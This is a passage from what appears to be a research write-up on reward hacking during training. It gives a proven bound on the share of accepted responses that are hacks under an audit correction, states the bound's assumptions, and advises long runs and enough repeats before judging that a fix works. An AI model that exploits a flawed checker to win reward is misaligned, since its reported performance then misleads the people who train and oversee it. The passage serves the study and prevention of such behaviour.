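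Prevention requires removing the advantage that hacks gain from the reward, or counteracting it throughout training. For the audit correction, Moya and colleagues prove a limit on q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on how effective it is, and D is an upper limit on the checker's push toward hacks. The first term fades with time, and the limit approaches D / 4λκ. A stronger correction lowers this level, but the proof does not guarantee that hacks disappear while the checker still pushes toward them. The proof assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and that the correction stays effective throughout training.

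To tell whether a fix prevents reward hacking or only delays it, a developer has to continue training well past the original onset, preferably until honest performance has leveled off. Even then, a few runs without reward hacking are weak evidence of prevention. If ten independent runs finish without an onset, the true onset rate within that number of steps could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and it could be higher in longer runs.
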